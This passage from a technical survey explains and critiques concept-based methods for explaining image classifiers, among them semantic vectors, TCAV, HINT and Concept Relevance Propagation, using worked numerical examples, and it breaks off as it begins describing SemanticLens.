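Gu and Tresp call their directions semantic vectors. To compute the vector for a concept, they take images that contain it and record which units in a layer are active on each image. They ignore the exact activation values because earlier studies had concluded that the pattern of non-zero activations matters more. Most of their experiments use fc1, the first fully connected layer of a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet.

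Write aᵢ for the pattern of image i, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every other. Gu and Tresp look for the vector v of length one that points as nearly as possible in the same direction as all the patterns. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Because v has length one, its total similarity to the patterns is

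Σ cos(aᵢ, v) = (Σ aᵢ/|aᵢ|) · v = A · v,

where A is the sum of the patterns after each has been rescaled to length one. A · v equals |A| times the cosine of the angle between A and v, so it is largest when v points the same way as A. The semantic vector is therefore A/|A|, and no training is necessary.

Here is an invented case with three images and four units:

| | Activations | Active or not | Rescaled to length one |
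|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| Image 2 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0 |
| Image 3 | 2, 1, 1, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

The vectors in the last column sum to (1.91, 1.21, 1.21, 0.50). Dividing by the length of this sum, 2.61, gives the semantic vector (0.73, 0.46, 0.46, 0.19). The fourth unit has the largest activation in the table but the smallest entry in the vector, because it is active in only one image. Gu and Tresp intend this, since a strong activation in one photograph may come from a cluttered background. They describe the entries as proportional to the units' activation rates, meaning the share of the concept's images in which each unit is active. The rates in the example are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so the entries are only roughly proportional to them. They would be exactly proportional if every image activated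 the same number of units.

The calculation uses only images that contain the concept. A unit that is active on almost every photograph will therefore have a large entry in every concept's vector, including those for "zebra" and "teapot".

### One neuron against a vector

Gu and Tresp's test on 50,000 images, in which masking the layer raised the probability of the correct class far more than raising one neuron did, also included two controls:

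| Change to the layer | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Raise the neuron most often active for the class | +0.000001 |
| Raise a random neuron | −0.0000007 |
| Apply a mask derived from the semantic vector | +0.19 |
| Apply the same mask with its entries shuffled | +0.000004 |

The mask keeps a neuron's activation if its entry in the semantic vector is above 0.5 and sets it to zero otherwise. Gu and Tresp conclude that concepts correspond to directions, not individual neurons.

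That conclusion is too strong, because the two interventions are too different. Raising a neuron adds activity there and leaves the other 4,095 neurons unchanged, while the mask deletes the activity of every neuron that the class seldom activates. Much of that deleted activity may support competing classes. Since the probabilities of all classes sum to one, weakening the competitors raises the correct class's probability even if the evidence for it stays the same. The shuffled mask does rule out that any deletion of that size would have worked. But a mask of ones and zeros discards the relative sizes of the vector's entries, so the experiment tests a set of neurons more than a direction.

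The comparison also puts single neurons at a disadvantage because it uses the neuron most often active for "zebra", which may be just as active for hundreds of other classes. It would be fairer to choose the neuron that best separates images of zebras from other images, then take steps of the same length along that neuron and along the vector.

Gu and Tresp don't specify which values the threshold of 0.5 applies to. They must be rescaled values, such as activation rates or entries divided by the largest entry, because a vector of length one can have at most three entries above 0.5 (the squares of four such entries would sum to more than 1). If the threshold applied to the original entries, the mask would silence all but at most three of the 4,096 neurons, and all of them for a typical class, whose vector is spread over hundreds of neurons. In the invented case, one entry of the vector is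 above 0.5, while three of the four activation rates are.

### From the whole model to one photograph

For their global explanation, Gu and Tresp projected the vectors for all 1,000 classes onto a plane. Living things and artefacts formed separate clusters, and the living things divided further into groups such as birds. The training labels did not include these broader categories. Gu and Tresp take this as evidence that the network learned a hierarchy of concepts. However, animals of one kind look alike, so visual similarity alone could produce the same clusters.

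They also measured how varied each concept is inside the network. A concept's diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its vector and the patterns of its images. In the invented case, the similarities for the three images add up to 2.61, so the average is 0.87 and the diversity is 0.13. Among the real classes, "scale" (the weighing instrument) was highly diverse and "indigo bird" was not. Diversity had a correlation of −0.52 with the network's top-1 accuracy on a class (how often its first guess is right) and −0.47 with its top-5 accuracy. The first correlation means that diversity accounts for about 27% of the variation in top-1 accuracy between classes, although it is calculated without using the network's answers.

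Vectors for 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours were computed from other image collections. The ImageNet photographs closest to the texture and material vectors showed the right texture or material, but those closest to the colour vectors did not show the right colour. Gu and Tresp infer that colour is not essential to the network. They add that accuracy fell only a little on grey images, and that retraining recovered the loss. The retraining shows that a network can do the task without colour, but it does not show whether the original network used colour.

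The similarity between two concepts' vectors serves as a measure of how relevant one concept is to the other. By this measure, "striped" is the texture closest to "zebra". The similarity reflects how much the two concepts activate the same units, so it can't show that stripes make the network predict "zebra".

Gu and Tresp explain single predictions in two ways. One reports the texture and material that best match a photograph. It labelled a stone wall "cracked" and "stone", a water bottle "crystalline" and "glass", and a dalmatian "freckled" and "plastic". The dalmatian was labelled "plastic" because the method always outputs a material, and no word in its list of materials describes a dog.

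The other way improves heatmaps, which some methods make by sending a signal backwards from a class output to the pixels. In a photograph of a car and a bicycle, two common versions (Guided Backpropagation and Gradient × Input) highlighted both objects whichever class Gu and Tresp chose. They then blocked the signal at every unit that had a low entry in the vector for the chosen class. With this change, the map for "car" concentrated on the car and the map for "bike" on the bicycle. This requires only one backward pass.

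To measure the improvement, they adapted the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object. They had noticed that always pointing at the centre of the image scores surprisingly well. Their version keeps the brightest part of the map, up to a chosen share of its total, and counts a hit only if everything kept lies inside the box. On both AlexNet and VGG16, the semantic vectors improved the score of both heatmap methods at every share they tried.

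A better score in this game means better localisation, but a faithful map can score badly. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a faithful map should highlight the snow, which lies outside the box around the dog. Blocking units according to which units a class usually activates could remove the unusual evidence that decided a particular prediction.

The vectors used for heatmaps also differ from those used to describe the model, although both are computed with the same method and list of words. Gu and Tresp compute the heatmap vectors at pool5, which still records where things are in the image, while their global results come from fc1.

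### Learning the weights

Fong and Vedaldi let the data determine how much each unit should count. They reuse the images and the strict threshold of Network Dissection, so each filter (the authors' word for a channel) marks only the places where it is most active. They then learn one weight per filter, so that the weighted sum of these marks predicts which pixels show the concept:

M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]).

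The bracket is 1 where filter k's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Single filters and combinations are tested in the same way here, so their results can be compared fairly, unlike those in Gu and Tresp's work. The weights must also fit pixels that don't show the concept, which a semantic vector does not have to do.

In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the learned weights marked a concept's pixels at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of the concepts. On the easier task of deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in an image, they did so for 88%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects. Performance at marking pixels peaked with 8 of the 256 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi also found that different concepts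 often shared filters. One filter that seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals helped detect sheep, horses and cows.

The most relevant result for local explanations is that the best "dog" filter marked nothing correctly in many ordinary photographs of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold, while masks from the combined filters remained recognisable even near the bottom of the range. Net2Vec can therefore show where a layer carries evidence of a dog in a single photograph, but not whether that evidence affected the answer, because it learns the weights without using the network's output.

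The direction also depends on the task used to find it. With weights learned for marking a concept's pixels, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse". With weights learned for detecting the concept anywhere in the image, the nearest were "muzzle" and "paw", presumably because an image with a muzzle usually contains a dog.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, bring in the network's output. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

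1. The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each image of a class such as "zebra", the method computes the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(x) · v. Here ∇h(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score rises as each unit's activation increases.
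4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is above zero.

If the gradient for one image is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. Any set of images gives a vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

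Thirty images per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell". The method also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". In a controlled experiment, the team trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then tested the networks without captions to see whether they had relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the test results. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps which one a network had relied on, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

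The sensitivity S(x) is computed for one image, but it is incomplete as a local explanation because it leaves out how strongly the concept is present. In the last hidden layer, the score is a weighted sum of activations, so the gradient is the list of weights. Every photograph therefore has the same sensitivity to "bed", even if it contains no bed. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, add that a positive sensitivity doesn't distinguish between a concept that could raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.92 and one that could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9. In very deep networks, the values are also unstable because the gradients are noisy, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Later methods combine the direction with a measure of relevance to score the concept's contribution to one prediction.

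TCAV can also rate a concept as important when the network does not use it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with the bars' colour varying at random. The network was 100% accurate on test images and colour was no help in the task, yet TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. The network had kept information about colour, and TCAV's score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, so a slight but consistent effect of colour on the gradient was enough to make it significant.

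One difficulty comes from using a classifier to find the direction. Suppose that stripes raise the activation of unit 1 only, while brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, raises units 1 and 2 together. The classifier separates striped images best by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the effect of brightness. The resulting vector has a negative weight on unit 2, although stripes have no effect on that unit. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this by subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. They tested both methods by adding or removing a concept, such as a timestamp, while keeping the rest of the image the same, which gave them the concept's true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to that direction, although the classifier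 separated the images better.

The difference of averages still picks up anything that tends to accompany the concept in the chosen images. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that a vector labelled "striped" may also represent another concept, such as "red", or only stripes on one side of the image. The choice of images without the concept can also change a vector's meaning substantially. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites evidence that vectors for one concept, computed from different probing datasets, can have low cosine similarity, so the same label can refer to quite different directions.

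### Ranking a group of units

*HINT* (Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer; Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) uses directions to link concepts to individual units. It takes its concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings that places "husky" under "canine", "mammal" and "animal". For each concept, it uses a heatmap method to select the regions of a layer that matter most to that concept, then trains a linear classifier to tell these regions from those of other concepts and from the background.

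The classifier's weights would be misleading scores for units that work together, so HINT uses Shapley values, which come from the problem of dividing a team's winnings fairly. It adds a unit to many random groups of other units and averages how much the classifier's output changes. A unit that helps only in combination with others can therefore still score highly. Classifiers located objects better with 20 units chosen this way than with 20 chosen by weight or at random.

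In a late layer of VGG-19, one unit ranked among the top ten for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine". Another ranked among the top ten for both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to car wheels. The number of units needed varied between networks. On ImageNet photographs, a tenth of the units in a VGG16 layer located objects correctly 65% of the time, and using 80% of them gave no improvement. In ResNet50, using 80% of the units instead of a tenth raised accuracy from 60% to 71%.

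For a single photograph, HINT can mark the region that its "bird" classifier responds to and list the units that classifier depends on. But the Shapley values measure how much each unit contributes to this added classifier, averaged over many images. A unit could matter greatly to the bird classifier and have little effect on the network's own prediction.

### Concepts that nobody supplied

All four methods can find only concepts that someone supplies. Net2Vec needs annotated images, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HINT can't handle concepts outside its hierarchy. TCAV is the most flexible, since a user can define a new concept with a few dozen pictures, but the user still has to think of it. Someone who tests a skin-cancer classifier for sensitivity to colour and texture will not discover that it relies on ruler marks. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by finding directions first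 and labelling them afterwards.

A longer list of concepts reduces the risk of leaving out one that matters. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computes vectors for 1,036 concepts in language models from pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. It also cites evidence that differences between average activations can outperform sparse autoencoder features at detecting a known concept and at steering a model towards it. Supplied concepts are therefore a good choice for testing a specific suspicion about a model, but they are poorly suited to discovering concepts that nobody thought to list.

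*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score, which estimates how much a list of concepts leaves out by measuring how much of a model's accuracy can be recovered from the concept scores alone. If the model is 80% accurate, guessing gives 10%, and the best reconstruction gives 59%, completeness is (59 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 0.7. One missing concept can reduce the score to zero. For example, if a model's answer depends on whether an odd number of ten independent yes-or-no features are present, knowing nine of them is no better than guessing.

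The related method in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the supplied concepts at once and reports the share that none of them explains. Considering the concepts together also reduces false alarms. The researchers tested a skin-cancer model trained on images without a microscope artefact, using test images in which the artefact often accompanied melanoma. A linear classifier of the kind TCAV uses gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, while their method gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing, but it doesn't show which one. It can also arise when the layer encodes a supplied concept in a way that no single direction captures.

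## Explaining one prediction with labelled units

To explain a single prediction with a catalogue of labelled units, researchers need to measure how much each unit contributed to that output. In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. Units in earlier layers affect the output only through later ones, so their contributions are harder to measure.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method from 2018, applies the simple arithmetic to labelled directions. It rewrites the weights for a class, w, as a sum of concept directions q, each with a coefficient s, plus a remainder r:

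w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r.

Multiplying both sides by the layer's activations φ(x) splits the class score in the same way. If q₁ is the direction for "bed", that concept contributes s₁(q₁ · φ(x)) to the score for "bedroom". The remainder contributes r · φ(x), the part of the score that the labelled concepts don't explain. The method also produces a coarse heatmap for each concept. However, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* points out that it works only at the last convolutional layer of networks that pool each feature map into a single number, and that someone has to supply the concepts. That paper introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which works at any layer and needs no list of concepts.

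### Dividing a score backwards

CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that gives every unit a share of one output. LRP starts with the score for a chosen class and works backwards. Suppose unit j computes its sum zⱼ by adding contributions from the units below it. The contribution from unit i is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, its activation times the weight of the connection. LRP divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to these contributions:

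Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

The relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it. Because the shares of each unit's relevance add up to the whole, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. If a unit's sum includes a constant, the constant takes a share too. A unit whose sum is negative outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance.

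A small invented network shows the calculation. Its input is a photograph of a dog on a lawn, reduced to four regions with one number each: the dog's back (3), its leg (2), the area around its eye (1) and the lawn (5). Three hidden units read these numbers:

- "Fur" adds the back, the leg and the eye area, so its activation is 6.
- "Eye" doubles the eye area, so its activation is 2.
- "Grass" doubles the lawn, so its activation is 10.

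Their weights towards "dog" are 0.5, 1 and −0.1, which gives the three units relevances of 3, 2 and −1. The score is the sum of these, 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The most active unit, "grass", lowers the score.

The next backward step divides the fur unit's relevance of 3 among its three regions in proportion to their contributions to the unit's sum (3 : 2 : 1), so the back gets 1.5, the leg 1 and the eye area 0.5. Each of the other two units takes input from only one region, which gets all of that unit's relevance.

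| Region | Through "fur" | Through "eye" | Through "grass" | LRP heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leg | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Eye area | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

LRP displays only the last column, where the eye area is brightest. A viewer would probably conclude that the network recognised the dog mainly by its eye, although "fur" contributed more. CRP's developers describe the same effect in a real photograph of a dog. The "eye" channel had less total relevance than the "fur" channel, but its relevance was concentrated on far fewer pixels, so it dominated the heatmap.

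The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's sum is 10 − 9 = 1 and its relevance is 1, the two inputs get relevances of 10 and −9. Practical versions of LRP change the rule to avoid this. LRP-ε makes the denominator slightly larger, while LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions and would give the first input all of the relevance. A unit's share therefore depends partly on which version the researcher chooses.

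### One heatmap per channel

CRP adds a mask to the backward pass, so that relevance flows only through chosen channels:

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ(x | θ).

Here θ is the set of choices, and mⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In the invented network, choosing "dog" at the output and "fur" in the hidden layer gives the "fur" column of the table as a heatmap. Choosing both "fur" and "eye" gives the sum of their columns. If the user chooses channels in two layers, the heatmap shows only the relevance that passes through chosen channels in both. Layers where the user chooses nothing have no mask.

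A single ordinary LRP pass gives the relevance of every channel, summed over all the positions in its map. The user picks a layer, and the software ranks that layer's channels by relevance and runs a masked pass for each of the top few. This takes less than a second on one graphics processor.

The main example for CRP is a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but heatmaps for other bird species highlight the head too. In one intermediate layer, CRP found two channels for dots, with their relevance on the torso, and this dotted texture was the most relevant feature. It also found channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, and one for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The "red spot" channel also detected a streak of red in the tail.

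Other predictions looked less trustworthy. Given an image of a man standing in water, a network correctly predicted "swimming trunks", but the five most relevant channels in a late layer responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and the water. None of them clearly responded to the trunks.

Masks in successive layers can also break a channel down into simpler ones. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" drew its relevance from lower channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown shapes and colourful feathers. This breakdown applies only to that photograph, and the same channel might depend on different lower channels in another.

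### Choosing examples by relevance

CRP measures what a channel contributed but does not label the channel. Its developers instead show the user example images, with everything blacked out except the parts that the channel responds to. Most labelling methods choose such examples by activation, but CRP's companion method, Relevance Maximization (RelMax), chooses the images in a dataset on which the channel has the highest relevance for an output. The examples show what the channel responds to when it helps the network reach an answer.

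The two rankings can lead to different labels. For channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16, the images with the highest activation show brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but the channel is most relevant for the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The developers conclude that the network uses the channel mainly for coarse patterns such as reptile scales, and that fruit and vegetables activate it more because their texture is similar but more colourful. In the alligator photograph at the top of the relevance ranking, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the layer's total relevance. In the ambulance photograph at the top of the activation ranking, it was 27th, with 0.8%.

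RelMax showed that a bird classifier uses channel 55 in its first layer to detect yellow feathers. Channel 55 responds strongly to yellow, but it and channel 38 both respond most strongly to green, so the two look like duplicates when judged by activation.

RelMax is also less sensitive to the arbitrary choice between ranking images by the sum of a channel's map and ranking them by its largest value. For one channel, the images ranked by summed activation showed maritime scenes, while those ranked by largest activation mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs. Both relevance rankings showed maritime scenes.

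Labels based on relevance are therefore more likely to describe a unit's effect, which matters more than its inputs when explaining a prediction. But they may leave out things that often activate the unit without helping the network, and the photograph in question could still contain them. The label and the unit's score also both depend on LRP, so if LRP gives a channel the wrong relevance, the examples are likely to repeat the error. Like examples chosen by activation, they are also extreme cases.

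### A watermark and four button channels

The developers found an unwanted shortcut in a VGG-16 network by starting from one photograph. The network had correctly labelled it "safe" (the kind that holds valuables), but the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. To find the channels responsible, they added up each channel's relevance within that band. Judging by the images that activated them most strongly, these channels seemed to detect thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. RelMax showed more specifically that the network mostly used them for white lettering.

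The team then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark channels contributed to the prediction but were not essential to it, because the network could still recognise the safe from other features. The test used a single photograph, so it doesn't show how much the network relies on watermarks in general.

The team then looked for the classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was most relevant. They included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and training images from all of these classes had similar watermarks, often too faint to notice. The network also used channel 361 legitimately, to detect a puma's whiskers and spider webs. Deleting the channel would damage some correct predictions, so the developers suggest correcting its use only in the affected classes. Explaining a single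 prediction had revealed the channel, but the team needed the survey of the whole model to see how far the problem extended.

In another case, four channels looked redundant. Channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 in a late layer of the network respond to similar parts of the same images, and their examples all show buttons or keys. Their relevance differed sharply between two classes:

| Channel | Examples show | For "remote control" | For "laptop computer" |
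|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | For | Against |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Against | For |
| 446 | A mixture of round and angular buttons | Little or none | Little or none |

Channel 446 matters more for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". A labelling method based on activation might well call all four channels "buttons". An explanation that used this label would be of little help, because it would give "buttons" as a reason both for and against "laptop computer". The developers illustrated the pattern with one photograph from each class, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

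### How much a short list covers

Published CRP explanations usually show about five channels. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel in the chosen layer was the one for cats' heads and fur, with 5.8% of the total relevance. The top five channels together therefore had at most 29%.

The developers measured this more systematically in a late layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels, using 250 random images. On average, it took 58 channels to cover 85% of the relevance in favour of the answer, and 100 to cover 95%. About 300 channels played no part in a typical prediction. When the developers set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, removing 14 reduced the output by 85%. When they started with the least relevant, the output stayed above 15% of its original value until only about four channels were left.

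They conclude that a person may need to study fewer channels than the relevance scores suggest. It seems at least as important that relevance does not measure the effect of removing a channel. If it did, removing 85% of the output would take 58 channels, not 14. Later layers combine channels in ways that a sum of separate shares doesn't capture, and setting many strong channels to zero may also give those layers inputs unlike any in training. The experiment supports CRP's ranking of channels, but removing a channel with a 5% share would not necessarily lower the score by 5%.

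### A test with people

The developers also tested whether CRP helps people judge a model. They trained two image classifiers. For the first, they added a black border to training images from only some classes, so the network learned to use the border as a clue. For the second, every training image had the border, which made it useless for telling classes apart. Cropping the border from test images reduced the first network's output by 31% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

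The study included 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 25 assigned to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw explanations of 14 predictions, seven from each network, and decided whether the border had influenced each prediction. Random guessing would give the right answer about half the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
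|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The other four methods produce ordinary heatmaps. People who saw CRP explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it affected the prediction (the true positive rate) and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it didn't (the true negative rate). They rated their explanations the least clear, probably because there was much more to read. People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did little better than guessing, so neither confidence nor perceived clarity is a good guide to whether an explanation works.

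The gap in accuracy is large, but its cause is uncertain. According to the supplement to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, the CRP group saw four channels, each with a heatmap, example images and a suggested text label. MILAN generated the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. The other groups saw a single heatmap and no words. A label that mentions a border could make the task easy by itself, so the study can't separate the benefit of CRP's calculation from the benefit of the examples or the labels. The result is still encouraging for the broader question of whether labelled units help people understand predictions, since the labels were part of the explanation that worked.

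The task was also easier than most real ones because the participants knew which flaw to look for. The developers acknowledge this and add that participants' technical training may have varied. The study does not show that CRP would help someone find a problem nobody had suspected.

### Several objects in one photograph

Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and segmentation models mark an object's pixels. An ordinary heatmap is of little use for explaining these models, because it often just resembles the box or the marked area. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts CRP by starting the backward pass from the score of one box, or from the pixels assigned to one class. Each object in a crowded photograph then gets its own ranking of channels. Activations can't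 provide these separate rankings, because a channel for horses is active whether the user asks about the horse or its rider.

They tested the rankings on four models by setting channels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how quickly the output fell. Rankings by relevance beat rankings by activation on all four. On YOLOv6, an object detector, LRP-ε scored 1.45 and average activation 1.00, where a higher score means a faster fall. But LRP was not always the best measure of relevance, since on the segmentation model DeepLabV3+ the plain gradient scored 3.66 and LRP-ε 3.24. The evidence for scoring channels by their effect on the output is therefore stronger than the evidence for LRP's particular rule.

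Because these datasets record where each object is, Dreyer and colleagues could also measure how much a channel relies on the background. Their context score is the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object. If a channel has a relevance of 8 inside the object and 2 outside, its context score is 0.2. To check the scores, they altered the backgrounds and recorded how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across the four models.

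Using the scores, they found that YOLOv6 relied on dogs to recognise frisbees. When they edited the dog out of one photograph, the model no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero reduced the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and made no significant difference otherwise. This average effect is modest, so the edited photograph was probably a borderline case, or the model also received information about the dog through other channels. Surfboards showed a similar pattern. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Removing the "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than removing the "surfboard" channels affected detections of people.

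### Where the names come from

With CRP, the user has to work out what the example images have in common. Its developers describe names such as "red spot" as their subjective reading, and they publish several cases they found hard to interpret. In one explanation of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels were located on the animal's face, but the example images did not make clear what the channels detected. A more varied set of examples sometimes helps. In the bird classifier, the examples for one channel showed whole birds of similar species, which share many features. Adding everyday photographs from ImageNet showed that the common feature was a pattern of small dots.

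Later methods add the names automatically. SemanticLens attaches text labels to CRP's channels. *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) names the units first and then calculates their contributions. Like CLIP-Dissect, it uses CLIP to compare a unit's top images with a list of words. It subtracts each image's similarity to an empty phrase such as "a photo of", so that only the word itself counts, and keeps every word that scores close to the best one. With a list of about 80,000 nouns, WWW found the exact class name for 64.5% of the output units of an ImageNet classifier, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect. But with Broden's much shorter list, it had slightly fewer exact matches than CLIP-Dissect.

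To explain one image, WWW estimates how much the class score would change if a unit's activation a were zero:

contribution = |a · ∂f/∂a|,

where ∂f/∂a is how fast the score f rises with the activation. In the last hidden layer this is simply the size of activation times weight. The vertical bars discard the sign, which is a serious loss. In the invented network, "grass" would have a contribution of 1 and appear as one of the reasons for "dog", although it lowered the score. The button channels that count for and against "laptop computer" would look alike too.

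WWW's most useful addition is to compare the explanation of one image with the average explanation for its predicted class. For a correctly classified photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the two lists of important units differed slightly, but their heatmaps were very similar. For one misclassified image, the heatmap's similarity was only 0.19 to the heatmap for the predicted class and 0.47 to that for the correct class. Ahn and colleagues found that low similarity identified wrong predictions better than a low probability for the top answer did, so an unusual explanation can warn of an error even when nobody understands the units in it.

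An explanation can also start from a named concept, such as "wheel" or "eye". Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, find a direction for the concept in one layer, using TCAV's classifier, Net2Vec or a similar method. They then run LRP back to that layer, project the relevance onto the direction, and continue to the pixels. The resulting heatmap is already labelled with the concept, which can be spread over many channels.

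This approach gives up conservation. In the invented network, the relevances of "fur", "eye" and "grass" are (3, 2, −1), which add up to the score of 4. Projecting them onto a concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) by the usual formula gives (2.88, 2.16, 0), which adds up to 5.04, more than the score. Motzkus and colleagues consider the loss of conservation acceptable because the projection is meant to filter out whatever is unrelated to the concept. The heatmap can still show where the concept matters, but its total is no longer a share of the prediction. They also found major differences in how the encodings of individual concepts showed up in single predictions, so an explanation can depend on how the researcher computed the direction.

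In some fields, specialists have already catalogued meaningful patterns. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that reads DNA and has an output for each cell type. It treats each filter as one concept and calculates which bases (the letters of the DNA sequence) affect a cell type's output through that filter. It then matches filters to motifs (short recurring patterns in DNA), which gives names to units whose examples most people couldn't interpret. Researchers have also adapted relevance methods to language models.

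### One concept per channel

CRP's heatmaps and scores are correct for a channel whatever it represents, but using them as explanations assumes that each channel represents one concept. Channel 350 responds to both cars and coarse patterns. If it is relevant to a photograph of a crocodile on a road, its score doesn't show which of the two was involved. The heatmap may show which if it falls clearly on the animal or on a car, but not if the animal and car overlap.

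The opposite problem occurs when several channels share a concept. The northern flicker's dots were split between two channels, and in an explanation of a hedge maze, four of the top five channels responded to stripes or parallel lines. Someone who compares single channels may underrate a concept that is spread over many of them. CRP can compute the combined relevance of a group of channels by masking them together, but the user first has to decide which channels belong in the group. The button channels show that similar activations are not enough to justify grouping channels.

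RelMax partly remedies the problem of channels with several meanings, because it can choose examples separately for each class. For one channel, the examples for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen" show red berries, red stripes and red combs, so the common feature is evidently the colour, although the channel's examples look miscellaneous at first. Other channels are harder to summarise. Dreyer and colleagues describe a channel that responds to the texture of waves, and the detector uses it for water around boats, blankets on beds and the feathers of birds. "Feathers" would be a more natural label for this channel in a photograph of a bird, but it would be wrong in a catalogue of the whole model. Choosing examples by class makes each local explanation easier to read, but the same unit may then have a different name in every explanation.

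## Describing and auditing a whole model with labelled units

Describing a whole model requires a name for each unit that holds for every photograph, and a summary of what the unit contributes across many predictions. With both, someone can list the concepts that a model uses for a class and compare them with the concepts it ought to use. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, built a system that does this for image models, using a vision-language model to name the units and CRP to measure their contributions. Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden (2024), in *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments*, cluster the inputs instead of labelling units, taking account of the local explanation of each prediction, to find the strategies a model follows.

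### From units to a searchable map

SemanticLens links units, images, words and predictions through three mappings:

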